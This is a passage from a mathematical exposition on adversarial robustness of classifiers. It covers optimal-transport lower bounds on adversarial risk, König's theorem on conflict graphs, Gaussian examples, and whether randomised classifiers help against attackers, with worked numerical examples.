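For networks without such a formula, another option is to make the attacker's problem concave by replacing the fixed budget with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared distance moved. If $\lambda$ is large enough compared with the curvature of the loss, the attacker's problem has a single maximum, gradient ascent finds it, and Danskin's theorem gives the gradient for the weights. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues object that the required penalty is enormous for real networks, and keeps the attacked points so close to the original data that adversarial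 training becomes almost the same as ordinary training.

They keep the penalty moderate and use a different property of the optimal attack, which maps every data point to a destination. If exchanging the destinations of two points with the same label would lower the total penalty, the map is not optimal, because the exchange leaves the loss unchanged. For example, if the penalty is squared distance on a line, sending 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 gives a total of $9+1=10$, and exchanging the destinations lowers it to $4+4=8$. Under an optimal map, no such exchange among any group of points lowers the penalty. This property is called cyclical monotonicity, and it holds even if the loss is not concave.

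Attacking each point separately by gradient ascent can violate this property when the data have two or more dimensions. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues restore it either by reassigning destinations within each batch or by using the gradient of a convex function as the attack, since such a gradient always has the property. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and control problems, both methods produced more robust models than standard adversarial training, and the convex-function method did best overall. The property narrows the search for a strong attack but does not identify the strongest one, because a poor local maximum can also satisfy it.

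## Optimal transport and the lowest possible error with two classes

A network can have a high adversarial risk because training missed the best weights, or because the two classes lie so close together that no classifier could do well. To tell these causes apart, we need to know the lowest adversarial risk over all measurable classifiers. With two classes, an exact formula for it comes from optimal transport, the theory of how to rearrange one distribution into another at the least cost.

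### Couplings and transport cost

Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the distributions of inputs with label $+1$ and label $-1$. A coupling of the two is a joint distribution $\pi$ of pairs $(x,x')$ in which $x$ has distribution $p_+$ and $x'$ has distribution $p_-$. In other words, it is a complete plan for pairing the mass of one class with the mass of the other. If pairing a unit of mass at $x$ with a unit at $x'$ costs $c(x,x')$, the optimal transport cost is that of the cheapest plan:

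$$C(p_+,p_-)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[c(x,x')\big].$$

Suppose the cost of a pair $(x,x')$ is 0 if $x=x'$ and 1 otherwise. The best plan then pairs as much mass as possible with mass at the same place, and its total cost is the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$, the largest value of $p_+(A)-p_-(A)$ over all regions $A$. Without an attacker, the lowest error rate for two equally common classes is $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$.

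Kantorovich duality expresses the same cost as a maximum. Imagine a haulier who buys mass at $x$ for a price $u(x)$ and sells it at $x'$ for $v(x')$. Customers accept only if the mark-up never exceeds the cost of moving the mass themselves, so $v(x')-u(x)\le c(x,x')$ for every pair. Averaging this inequality over any coupling shows that the haulier's profit cannot exceed the cost of any plan. Under mild conditions on $c$, the best prices close the difference:

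$$C(p_+,p_-)=\sup_{u,v}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p_-}[v(x')]-\mathbb{E}_{p_+}[u(x)]\Big\}.$$

This is linear programming duality again, extended to infinitely many points. If a plan and a set of prices have the same total, both are optimal.

### Points that the attacker can bring together

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, start from a simple observation. If the attacker can move two differently labelled points to the same place, a deterministic classifier gives one answer there, which is wrong for one of the two points. They therefore set $c_\varepsilon(x,x')=0$ if the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ and $x'$ meet, and $c_\varepsilon(x,x')=1$ if they do not. Write $C_\varepsilon$ for the resulting transport cost. Their theorem for two equally common classes is

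$$\min_f R_\varepsilon(f)=\tfrac12\big(1-C_\varepsilon(p_+,p_-)\big),$$

where $f$ ranges over all measurable classifiers. If no mass can be paired for free, the cost is 1 and some classifier has zero adversarial risk. If all of it can, the cost is 0 and no classifier beats a constant answer. The latter happens in the example with the classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$, where the budget is large enough for every point to meet the points of the other class.

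In ordinary space, two balls of radius $\varepsilon$ meet exactly when their centres are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, since both then contain the midpoint. This can fail if inputs take only whole-number values. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the values 0 and 3 are $2\varepsilon$ apart, but an attacker can raise 0 only to 1 and lower 3 only to 2.

Half of the theorem follows from the haulier's prices, because every classifier $f$ gives a valid set of prices. For a point $x$ with label $+1$, let $u(x)$ be 0 if $f$ is right throughout the ball around $x$ and 1 otherwise. For a point $x'$ with label $-1$, let $v(x')$ be 1 if $f$ is right throughout the ball around $x'$ and 0 otherwise. The mark-up $v(x')-u(x)$ is 1 only if $f$ is right throughout both balls. The balls then cannot meet, so the pair costs 1 and the prices are valid. The profit is the probability that $f$ withstands attack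 on class $-1$ minus the probability that it fails on class $+1$, which equals $1-2R_\varepsilon(f)$. Hence $1-2R_\varepsilon(f)\le C_\varepsilon$ for every classifier. The other half of the proof is to find a classifier that reaches equality.

### The proof for finite data

Suppose that each class has $n$ points, each with weight $1/(2n)$. The conflict graph has a vertex for every data point and an edge between any two differently labelled points whose balls meet. With two classes the graph is bipartite, meaning that every edge joins a point in one class to a point in the other. A matching is a set of edges that share no vertices. Let $m$ be the number of edges in the largest matching.

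The attacker can move the two points of every matched pair to the same location, so every classifier makes at least one error on each pair and has an adversarial risk of at least $m/(2n)$.

A classifier that makes only $m$ errors can be built from a smallest vertex cover, where a vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every edge. By König's theorem, the smallest vertex cover in a bipartite graph has exactly as many points as the largest matching has edges. Once such a cover is removed, no two remaining points are in conflict. The classifier can answer $+1$ on the balls around the remaining points with label $+1$, and $-1$ everywhere else. It stays correct under attack at every point outside the cover, so its adversarial risk is at most $m/(2n)$.

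To prove König's theorem, we take a largest matching and consider every walk that starts at an unmatched $+1$ point, goes to the $-1$ side along edges outside the matching, and returns along edges in it. The cover consists of the $-1$ points that some walk visits and the $+1$ points that no walk visits.

- The cover touches every edge. If a walk reaches the $+1$ end of an edge, it can continue to the $-1$ end, unless the edge is in the matching, in which case the walk has just come from there.
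- Every point in the cover has a partner. A $+1$ point without one would be the start of a walk. If a walk reached a $-1$ point without one, exchanging the matched and unmatched edges along the walk would produce a larger matching.
- No matched pair has both points in the cover, because a walk that reaches the $-1$ point goes on to its partner.

The cover therefore has at most $m$ points. It cannot have fewer, since it must include a point from each of the $m$ matched pairs.

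Two sets of $n$ equally weighted points have an optimal transport coupling that pairs them one to one. At most $m$ pairs can have zero cost, so the optimal transport cost is $1-m/n$. Half of 1 minus this cost is $m/(2n)$, in agreement with the theorem. The argument also gives a pure equilibrium, made up of the classifier built from the cover and the attack that brings each matched pair together.

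### An example with six points

In an example with six points on a line, each with weight 1/6, and a budget of 1, two points conflict if they have different labels and are at most 2 apart.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | $+1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| In conflict with | 2 | 2 | 0, 1, 4 | 2, 5, 6 | 4 | 4 |

The largest matching has two edges, for example 1 with 2 and 4 with 5. Pairing 2 with 4 first rules out any other pair and gives a lower bound of only 1/6. The smallest cover is the points at 2 and 4. A classifier that answers $+1$ to the left of 3 and $-1$ from 3 onwards gets these two points wrong and withstands attack at the other four. Its adversarial risk is 1/3, which matches the lower bound from the two pairs. The transport plan pairs 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 at no cost, and 0 with 6 at a cost of 1. When each class has a total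 mass of 1, the transport cost is 1/3, and the formula gives $\frac12(1-\frac13)=\frac13$.

All six points are different, so a classifier with boundaries at 1.5, 3 and 4.5 makes no mistakes on clean data. Under attack, however, it fails at 1, 2, 4 and 5, so its adversarial risk is 2/3. The classifier with the single boundary at 3 halves this risk to 1/3 but makes two errors on clean data.

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) uses the conflict graph to bound the surrogate loss as well. Let $q_i$ be the lowest probability that a classifier gives to the correct label of point $i$ anywhere in its ball. If points $i$ and $j$ conflict, then $q_i+q_j\le1$, because the probabilities of the two labels sum to 1 where the balls meet. Minimizing the average of $-\log q_i$ under these constraints is a convex problem, and the minimum is the lowest possible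 cross-entropy under attack. In the example, the solution gives probability 1/3 to the correct labels at 2 and 4 and 2/3 at the other points. The loss is about 0.64, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that always gives each label probability 1/2.

### From finite data to distributions

For continuous data, Bhagoji and colleagues replace the largest matching with an optimal coupling. They start from the mass that the coupling pairs at a cost of 1 and follow alternating chains, much like the walks in the proof of König's theorem. An optimal coupling is cyclically monotone, meaning that exchanging partners cannot lower its cost. No chain can therefore correspond to a larger matching, and the chains define a classifier that attains the bound.

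A shorter proof uses Strassen's theorem, which is Kantorovich duality for costs of 0 and 1. Write $B^r$ for the set of all points within distance $r$ of $B$. Then

$$C_\varepsilon(p_+,p_-)=\sup_{B\ \text{closed}}\ \big[p_-(B)-p_+(B^{2\varepsilon})\big].$$

The mass of class $-1$ in $B$ can be paired for free only with mass of class $+1$ in $B^{2\varepsilon}$, so any excess must cost 1 per unit. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, turn such a set into a classifier. Let it answer $-1$ on $B^\varepsilon$ and $+1$ elsewhere. It withstands attack at every $-1$ point in $B$, and it can fail only at those $+1$ points that lie within $2\varepsilon$ of $B$. Its adversarial risk is therefore at most

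$$\tfrac12\big(1-p_-(B)+p_+(B^{2\varepsilon})\big),$$

and choosing $B$ well brings this as close to $\frac12(1-C_\varepsilon)$ as desired. In the six-point example, $B=\{5,6\}$ contains 2/3 of class $-1$ and has 1/3 of class $+1$ within a distance of 2, so the excess is again 1/3.

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derived the same identity independently of Pydi and Jog and presented the lower bound on the risk as an extension of work by Bhagoji and colleagues. Dohmatob's version covers attacks that cannot be described by a distance, such as erasing pixels, but the lower bound may not be attainable for such general attacks.

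Dohmatob also shows what the transport plan means for the attacker. Take an optimal coupling, move both points of every free pair to their midpoint, and leave the rest of the data alone. The two attacked classes now coincide except for the mass that the plan pairs at a cost of 1. No attack can make them more alike, because any mass that coincides after an attack could have been paired for free before it. The transport cost is therefore the smallest total variation distance that the attacker can create between the classes:

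$$C_\varepsilon(p_+,p_-)=\min\big\{\mathrm{TV}(q_+,q_-):\ W_\infty(p_+,q_+)\le\varepsilon,\ W_\infty(p_-,q_-)\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

In their later paper, Pydi and Jog prove this equality for complete, separable metric spaces in which any two points have a midpoint. The left side determines the min-max and the right side the max-min, so the duality gap is zero, even though the defender does not randomise and the 0-1 loss satisfies neither the convexity nor the continuity conditions of Sion's theorem.

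The attacker may still need to split the mass at a single point. In an example from Dohmatob, rescaled here to a budget of 1, class $+1$ has a third of its mass at each of $-2$, 0 and 2, and class $-1$ has half at $-2$ and half at 2. The attacker can make the classes identical by sending half of the mass at 0 left and half right, which forces an error rate of 1/2. An attacker who must send all the mass at 0 to one place can force an error rate of at most 5/12. If both classes have densities, the attacker can do just as well with a deterministic map.

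A classifier with the lowest possible error on attacked data can have a higher error under a different attack. Dohmatob therefore goes too far in inferring from these formulas that developers should do ordinary training on attacked data instead of adversarial training. In the six-point example, the optimal attack moves the points at 1 and 2 to 1.5 and the points at 4 and 5 to 4.5. A classifier that predicts $+1$ only to the left of 0.5 has an error rate of 1/3 on the attacked data, which is the lowest possible. But the attacker can respond by moving the point at 0 past 0.5. This adds a third error to those at 1 and 4, so the classifier's adversarial risk is 1/2.

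The transport cost is easy to compute for a finite dataset. Bhagoji and colleagues did this for pairs of image classes by listing the distances between all pairs of differently labelled points, replacing each distance with 1 if it exceeds $2\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise, and running a standard assignment algorithm. If the points have different weights, a linear program can be used instead. The resulting minimum error is exact for the dataset but tends to be too low for the underlying distribution, because a classifier can exploit accidental gaps between sampled points. Dohmatob notes that the number of samples needed to estimate the true cost well typically grows exponentially with the dimension, which is a serious limitation for images.

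### Two normal distributions

For some distributions the cost has a formula, so no sampling is necessary. Let the two classes be normal with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Bhagoji and colleagues consider an attacker who shifts all inputs with label $+1$ by $-z$ and all inputs with label $-1$ by $+z$, where $\|z\|\le\varepsilon$. The attacked classes are normal with means $\pm(\mu-z)$. The lowest error rate on them is $\Phi(-\alpha)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and

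$$\alpha=\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)} .$$

The attacker picks the shift $z^*$ that minimizes $\alpha$. If $\alpha^*$ is this minimum, no classifier can have an adversarial risk below $\Phi(-\alpha^*)$.

A linear classifier attains this bound. If it labels $x$ by the sign of $w^\top x$, the attacker can push the score towards the wrong side by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the largest value of $w^\top z$ over all $z$ with $\|z\|\le1$. For a limit on the change to each feature, this is the sum of the absolute weights. The adversarial risk is then

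$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^\top\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_*}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

Let $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z^*)$. Since no other permitted shift brings the classes closer together, $w^\top z$ is largest at $z^*$, so $\varepsilon\|w\|_*=w^\top z^*$. The numerator becomes $w^\top(\mu-z^*)=(\alpha^*)^2$ and the denominator is $\alpha^*$, so the risk is exactly $\Phi(-\alpha^*)$. The constant shift and the linear classifier are therefore both optimal, even though the attacker may move each point by a different amount and the defender may use any boundary. Dohmatob uses Sion's theorem to show that the two optimisations have the same value. The theorem applies because $w^\top(\mu-z)$ is linear in each player's choice.

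Suppose that $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, $\mu=(2,\,0.3)$, and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.5. The attacker lowers the mean of the first feature from 2 to 1.5. The second mean is only 0.3, so the attacker can reduce it to 0. This leaves $\mu-z^*=(1.5,\,0)$, so the best classifier under attack uses only the first feature.

| Weights | Error on clean data | Error under attack |
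|---|---|---|
| $(2,\,0.3)$, best for clean data | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| $(1,\,0)$, best under attack | 2.3% | 6.7% |

The attack raises the lowest possible error from about 2.2% to 6.7%. The choice between the two classifiers matters little here, but it matters a great deal when there are many weak features. With 100 features of mean 0.3 instead of one, the best classifier for clean data has an error rate of 0.016%, which rises to 80% under attack. The classifier that ignores all the weak features still has an error rate of 2.3% on clean data and 6.7% under attack.

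In general, when $\Sigma$ is diagonal with variances $\sigma_i^2$ and the attacker may change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$, Dohmatob's calculation gives

$$(\alpha^*)^2=\sum_i\frac{\max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\,0)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

A feature with $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$ contributes nothing, which agrees with Balcan and colleagues' finding for non-robust features under a different loss. Bhagoji and colleagues trace such features to a mismatch between the shapes of the attacker's ball and the data. If the shapes match, as with a Euclidean budget and $\Sigma=I$, the same classifier is optimal for every budget up to the length of $\mu$, and there is no trade-off. In the example, the lowest possible error with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 is 6.4%.

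### Optimal couplings on a line

Pydi and Jog find the best classifier for several other pairs of distributions on a line by guessing both a classifier and a coupling. The coupling gives an upper bound on the transport cost and the classifier gives a lower bound, so if the bounds are equal, both guesses are optimal. The classifier is usually easy to guess, but the coupling is hard.

When two normal distributions have the same mean but different variances, the best classifier assigns the middle of the line to the narrow class and both tails to the wide one. Let $g$ be the density of the narrow class and $h$ that of the wide class. The boundaries are at $\pm b$, where

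$$h(b+\varepsilon)=g(b-\varepsilon).$$

The matching coupling pairs all the wide class's mass between $-b-\varepsilon$ and $b+\varepsilon$, and all the narrow class's mass beyond $\pm(b-\varepsilon)$, at zero transport cost. Only the excess mass of the wide class in the tails and of the narrow class in the middle has a positive cost.

With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a budget of 0.5, the boundary moves from 1.36 to 2.35:

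| Boundaries | Error on clean data | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| $\pm1.36$, best for clean data | 33.9% | 51.9% |
| $\pm2.35$, best under attack | 38.9% | 45.5% |

Under attack, the best classifier for clean data can do worse than one that always gives the same answer. Attacks can also raise the lowest possible error. If one class is uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the other on $[-4,4]$, an attack budget of 0.5 widens the region that the best classifier assigns to the first class from $[-1,1]$ to $[-1.5,1.5]$ and doubles the lowest possible error from 1/8 to 1/4.

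The best classifier can also change abruptly with the budget. If two normal distributions on a line have equal variances, the best boundary stays halfway between the means until the budget reaches half the distance between them. From then on, the attacker can make the classes identical, so a constant answer is optimal. Pydi and Jog show that, for any two distributions, the transport cost is zero exactly when $W_\infty(p_+,p_-)\le2\varepsilon$. Two normal distributions with different variances never meet this condition because their tails are too different, so some classifier does slightly better than a constant answer at any budget.

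Where no exact coupling is available, any coupling still gives a valid lower bound on the risk. For example, suppose that 99% of each class lies within a distance $r$ of its centre and that the centres are $s$ apart. If the budget is at least $r+s/2$, then under any coupling at least 98% of the mass is in pairs that can meet, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 49%. Dohmatob proves general bounds of this kind. They apply even if the classes do not overlap and some classifier is perfect on clean data. Pydi and Jog and Dohmatob also both give a bound in terms of the $p$-Wasserstein distance,

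$$R_\varepsilon(f)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\left[1-\left(\frac{W_p(p_+,p_-)}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{p}\right],$$

but it can be very loose. For two normal distributions with equal variances it stays at or below zero until the budget reaches half the distance between the means, where the true lowest error is already 1/2.

### Classes of unequal size

If one class is more common than the other, some of its mass has no possible partner. Let label $+1$ have probability $w\le1/2$. Pydi and Jog extended Strassen's theorem to distributions with different total mass in their later paper, and derived the formula

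$$\inf_f R_\varepsilon(f)=w\Big(1-\inf_{q}\,C_\varepsilon(p_+,q)\Big),$$

where $q$ ranges over the probability distributions that satisfy $wq\le(1-w)p_-$ everywhere. This condition lets the transport plan choose which part of the larger class to use, as long as it does not use more mass than there is at any place. They proved the extended theorem for finitely many points with linear programming duality and then passed to the limit.

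The formula means that, whether or not the classes are equally likely, the lowest adversarial risk is the largest amount of mass in one class that can be paired with an equal amount in the other so that the balls around the two points in each pair meet. Each unit of paired mass forces one unit of error, and a classifier can avoid all other errors or come arbitrarily close to doing so.

In the six-point example, suppose the three points with label $+1$ have total probability $w$, divided equally, and the three points with label $-1$ have total probability $1-w$, also divided equally. The classifier with its boundary at 3 gets one point of each class wrong, so its adversarial risk is $w/3+(1-w)/3=1/3$ for every $w$. A classifier that always answers $-1$ has risk $w$. If $w$ is at least 1/3, the plan can pair exactly 1/3 of the total mass, and the boundary at 3 is optimal. If $w$ is smaller,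 the plan can pair all the mass with label $+1$, and always answering $-1$ is optimal.

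## The case for randomised classifiers, 2020 and 2021

With two classes, a fixed budget and every measurable classifier available, the defender can do as well with a single deterministic classifier as with a randomised one. In 2020 Pinot and colleagues argued instead that the defender should randomise. Their game also has two classes and a budget $\varepsilon$. The classifier is the sign of a continuous score, a score of zero counts as an error, and the attacker moves points with deterministic functions $T_y$. They also assume full support, meaning that each class has some probability in every region of the input space, however small. The most important difference is that their attacker is penalised for moving points.

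### A price on every move

An attacker who is limited only by a budget has no reason to leave any point alone, even one that the classifier already gets wrong. Pinot and colleagues consider this unrealistic. In the case of a self-driving car, it would mean altering every image that the camera might receive on any trip. They therefore give the attacker the payoff

$$R(f,T)-\lambda\,\Omega(T),\qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

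where $R(f,T)$ is the error rate of $f$ on the attacked data. The penalty $\Omega(T)$ takes one of two forms. The mass penalty is the probability that the attacker moves a point, and stands for a limit on how often the attacker can query the classifier. The norm penalty is the average distance moved, which a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner also minimises.

Without a penalty, the game can have a pure equilibrium that Pinot and colleagues call trivial. Suppose the two classes are equally common and normally distributed on a line, with means $1$ and $-1$ and variance 1, and the attacker's budget is 0.5. The attacker shifts each class towards the other by the full budget, so the means become $0.5$ and $-0.5$. A boundary at 0 is still the best reply to the shifted data, and the shift is a best reply to that boundary because it moves every point within reach to the wrong side. Bhagoji and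 colleagues used the same constant shift in their bound for normal distributions.

The equilibrium looks artificial because most of these moves cause no errors, but it depends on them. When points of class $+1$ between 0.5 and 1 move, they do not cross the boundary, but they refill the strip between 0 and 0.5, so $+1$ remains the right prediction there. Once the attacker is penalised for moving points, it stops making the moves that cause no errors, and the strip loses all its points of class $+1$.

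### Why no pure equilibrium survives

Under either penalty, the attacker's best reply is to move only the points that $f$ classifies correctly and that lie within $\varepsilon$ of a place where $f$ would get them wrong. A successful move always gains the attacker more than the penalty, since $\lambda$ is below 1 and Pinot and colleagues also assume a budget below 1. Under the mass penalty, the attacker can move such a point anywhere within $\varepsilon$ on the other side of the boundary. Under the norm penalty, the attacker moves it to the nearest point of the boundary, where the score of zero already counts as an error.

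The defender's best reply to a fixed attack predicts the majority class at each point, so wherever it predicts $+1$, the attacked data contain at least as much mass of class $+1$ as of class $-1$.

No classifier with a boundary can satisfy both conditions. The attacker moves every point of class $+1$ out of the strip where $f$ answers $+1$ and the boundary is within reach. Full support guarantees that the strip also contains points of class $-1$, which $f$ already misclassifies, so the attacker leaves them there. After the attack the strip contains only class $-1$, so the defender would do better to answer $-1$ there. Hence $f$ is not a best reply to the best attack on $f$, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

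In the example with means $\pm1$, the attack on the boundary at 0 raises the error rate from 15.9% to 30.9%. If the attack uses the mass penalty and the defender then changes the classifier's answer in the strips on both sides of 0, the error rate on the attacked data falls to 6.7%. But a new attack on this changed classifier raises the error rate to 50%.

The assumption of full support is essential. Without it, the classes can lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Some classifier then has zero adversarial risk, the attacker does best by moving nothing, and these two strategies form a pure equilibrium. The proof also omits constant classifiers, which have no decision boundary. If one label is more likely at every input, always predicting that label is part of a pure equilibrium.

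Pinot and colleagues infer from the theorem that no deterministic classifier is optimal against all attacks. That does not follow, since a best first move can exist without an equilibrium. Under the mass penalty, the attacker's net payoff is 1 at a point that $f$ already gets wrong, $1-\lambda$ at a point that $f$ gets right but an attack can turn into an error, and 0 elsewhere. The highest total payoff against $f$ is therefore

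$$\lambda R_0(f)+(1-\lambda)R_\varepsilon(f),$$

a weighted average of the ordinary error rate and the adversarial risk. In the example, the boundary at 0 minimises both terms, so it is the best deterministic classifier with or without the penalty.

They also infer that the pure max-min is always strictly below the pure min-max, and therefore that an attack designed to work on every classifier is weaker than one designed for a particular classifier. The absence of an equilibrium does not prove this either, because the two values can be equal when one player has no optimal strategy.

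### Mixing in a second classifier

The main theorem of Pinot and colleagues concerns a defender who uses a classifier $f_1$ most of the time and, with a small probability $r$, a second classifier $f_2$ that is a best reply to the best attack on $f_1$. Each classifier in this mixture affects the answer to every input in proportion to its probability, whereas in a voting ensemble a majority can overrule the other members.

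By the theorem, the mixture has a strictly lower worst-case payoff than $f_1$ under the mass penalty whenever $r$ is smaller than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. In the proof, $f_2$ agrees with $f_1$ except in the strip where $f_1$ outputs $+1$ within reach of the boundary, and there $f_2$ outputs $-1$. The attacker's highest net payoff changes as follows.

| Type of point | Against $f_1$ | Against the mixture |
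|---|---|---|
| Class $-1$, in the strip | $1$ | $1-r$ |
| Class $-1$, moved into the strip by the attack on $f_1$ | $1-\lambda$ | $1-\lambda-r$ |
| Class $+1$, in the strip | $1-\lambda$ | $1-\lambda$ |
| Class $+1$, outside the strip but within reach of it | $0$ | $0$ |

The last row shows why $r$ must be small. The attacker could now move a point of class $+1$ into the strip, where $f_2$ misclassifies it. This causes an error with probability $r$ but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, so it is not worth doing. The improvement therefore depends on the penalty and vanishes as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

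In the example, suppose $\lambda=0.1$, $f_1$ has its boundary at 0 and $f_2$ has its boundary at 0.5. If the defender uses $f_2$ with probability 0.05 instead of always using $f_1$, the attacker's best payoff falls from 29.4% to 28.8%. Against any fixed attack, at least one of the two classifiers does as well as the mixture, so the pure max-min is at most 28.8% and the duality gap is positive. But if moves are not penalised, the mixture has an adversarial risk of 31.0%, compared with 30.9% for $f_1$ alone.

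The norm penalty is almost zero for a short move, so the second classifier, $f_2$, may change its answer only at a distance of at least $\delta$ from the region where $f_1$ was safe, and $r$ must be smaller than $\lambda\delta$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\delta=0.25$, the defender must use $f_2$ less than 2.5% of the time.

### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method, which they called Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT). It has three steps:

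- train a network $f_1$ by ordinary adversarial training;
- attack the training images to fool $f_1$, and train a second network $f_2$ on the results without further attacks;
- choose the probability of using $f_2$ by trying several values.

The mixture used $f_2$ with probability 0.2. In the tests, the attacker knew both networks and this probability, and used gradients that accounted for the whole mixture. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 0.031 per pixel value and under the Carlini–Wagner attack with three Euclidean budgets.

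| | Clean | PGD | Budget 0.4 | Budget 0.6 | Budget 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Mixture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.26 to 0.40. These gains were large at the time, but the comparison on CIFAR-10 favoured the mixture. The single network in the table had the best clean accuracy, while the mixture began with a network chosen for its accuracy under attack, which scored 0.46 alone. When the mixture began with the table's network, it scored 0.52. A fair estimate of the gain under PGD on CIFAR-10 is therefore 9 or 10 points instead of 13.

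The experiment also had little to do with the theorem. Its data had more than two classes. PGD also has no penalty for moving a point, so the reason a small amount of randomness helped in the penalised game does not apply. Later attacks removed the advantage.

Pinot and colleagues also illustrate the benefit of mixing in a drawing of a few labelled points, again without a penalty. The attacker can fool the original classifier on 8 points and an adversarially trained one on 7. A fair coin toss between the original classifier and a second one reduces the expected number to 6.5. But the drawing compares the mixture with only one retrained classifier. The argument from matchings and covers gives a deterministic classifier that does at least as well as any mixture when there are two classes, finitely many points and no limit on the classifier's shape.

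### A zero gap when both players randomise

Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both players may randomise. Their attacker would then choose a probability distribution over pairs of functions $T_y$, and they could not show that the set of such distributions was compact. Meunier and colleagues avoided the problem in 2021 by letting the attacker choose an attacked distribution $Q$ directly from the reachable set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$. They also dropped the penalty and allowed any number of classes.

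The defender chooses a probability distribution $\mu$ over a parameter space $\Theta$, which might contain all weight settings of a neural network. Let $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ be the loss of the classifier with parameters $\theta$. The theorem assumes that

- the loss is measurable and never negative;
- some constant $M$ bounds the loss for all parameters and inputs;
- the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input for each $\theta$.

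The 0-1 loss meets these conditions if the scores vary continuously and a score of zero counts as an error. Cross-entropy has no upper bound in general, but it has one if the weights and inputs are bounded.

The reachable set is convex because the attacker can randomise between two permissible attacks. If one attack sends a point left and another sends it right, the attacker can toss a coin to choose between them, and the point still moves no farther than $\varepsilon$. The resulting distribution is the average of the distributions that the two attacks produce.

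The proof of compactness has two steps. For any small $\eta$, some compact set $K$ contains all but a share $\eta$ of the original data. Every attack leaves at least a share $1-\eta$ of the mass within $\varepsilon$ of $K$. This larger set is also compact if closed balls in the input space are compact, as they are in finite dimensions. A sequence of attacks therefore cannot push mass off to infinity, which was the problem in the game of naming the bigger integer. By Prokhorov's theorem, every sequence of attacks then has a subsequence that converges to some distribution.

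This limit is a permissible attack. Each attack in the sequence has a transport plan that pairs original points with their destinations, and a subsequence of these plans converges. The limit plan still starts from the original data, and its paired points are still at most $\varepsilon$ apart because the condition allows a distance of exactly $\varepsilon$.

Once the defender mixes classifiers, the payoff is

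$$R(\mu,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

This payoff is linear in $\mu$ for a fixed attack and in $Q$ for a fixed mixture, however complicated the networks are. Choosing between two networks with a fair coin always gives an expected loss equal to the average of their losses, whereas averaging their weights can produce a useless network. The payoff is also upper semicontinuous in $Q$, because the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input.

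These are the conditions of a version of Fan's minimax theorem in which only the attacker's set has to be compact, so networks with unbounded weights pose no difficulty. Hence

$$\inf_{\mu}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}R(\mu,Q)\;=\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\ \inf_{\mu}\,R(\mu,Q).$$

Meunier and colleagues take this as a sign that randomising could make classifiers substantially more robust. The theorem does not settle that question, but it does give a way to measure the benefit. Against a fixed distribution $Q$, a mixture cannot do better than the best of its members, so the max-min is the same whether or not the defender may randomise. Therefore

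$$\max_Q\inf_\theta R(\theta,Q)\;=\;\inf_\mu\max_Q R(\mu,Q)\;\le\;\inf_\theta\max_Q R(\theta,Q).$$

The largest reduction in loss that the defender can get by randomising is the difference between the two sides of the inequality, which is the duality gap of the game with deterministic classifiers. In the example with $f_1(x)=-x-\frac12$ and $f_2(x)=x-\frac12$, the two sides are 3/4 and 1, so randomising reduces the loss by 1/4. (The gap there was 1/2 when the attacker could not randomise either.) With two classes and all measurable classifiers allowed, the gap is zero under the conditions of the transport formula, so randomising does not reduce the loss.

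Meunier and colleagues prove that randomising is also unnecessary if $\Theta$ is convex and the loss is convex in $\theta$. They attach little importance to this result, since earlier work had shown that no convex loss is a reliable substitute for the 0-1 loss under attack. They leave open exactly when randomising is necessary.

### An optimal attack without an optimal classifier

An optimal attack $Q^*$ always exists, because the reachable set is compact and the payoff is upper semicontinuous, but the defender may have no optimal mixture.

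Suppose that all inputs have label $+1$ and are spread evenly between $\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The defender chooses $w$ between 0 and 1, and the score is

$$f_w(x)=w(x-w).$$

For positive $w$, the classifier is correct only on inputs above $w$. The attacker's best move is to shift every input down by $\varepsilon$, which spreads the inputs evenly between 0 and 1 and gives an adversarial risk of $w$. The defender therefore wants the smallest possible $w$, but at $w=0$ the score is zero everywhere and every input counts as an error. The min-max and the max-min are both 0, but every classifier and every mixture of classifiers has a positive adversarial risk.

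Meunier and colleagues show that an optimal mixture exists if $\Theta$ is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in $\theta$. The example has a compact $\Theta$, but its loss jumps up at $w=0$, so it is not lower semicontinuous. Cross-entropy for networks with bounded weights and inputs meets both conditions. The 0-1 loss is usually not lower semicontinuous.

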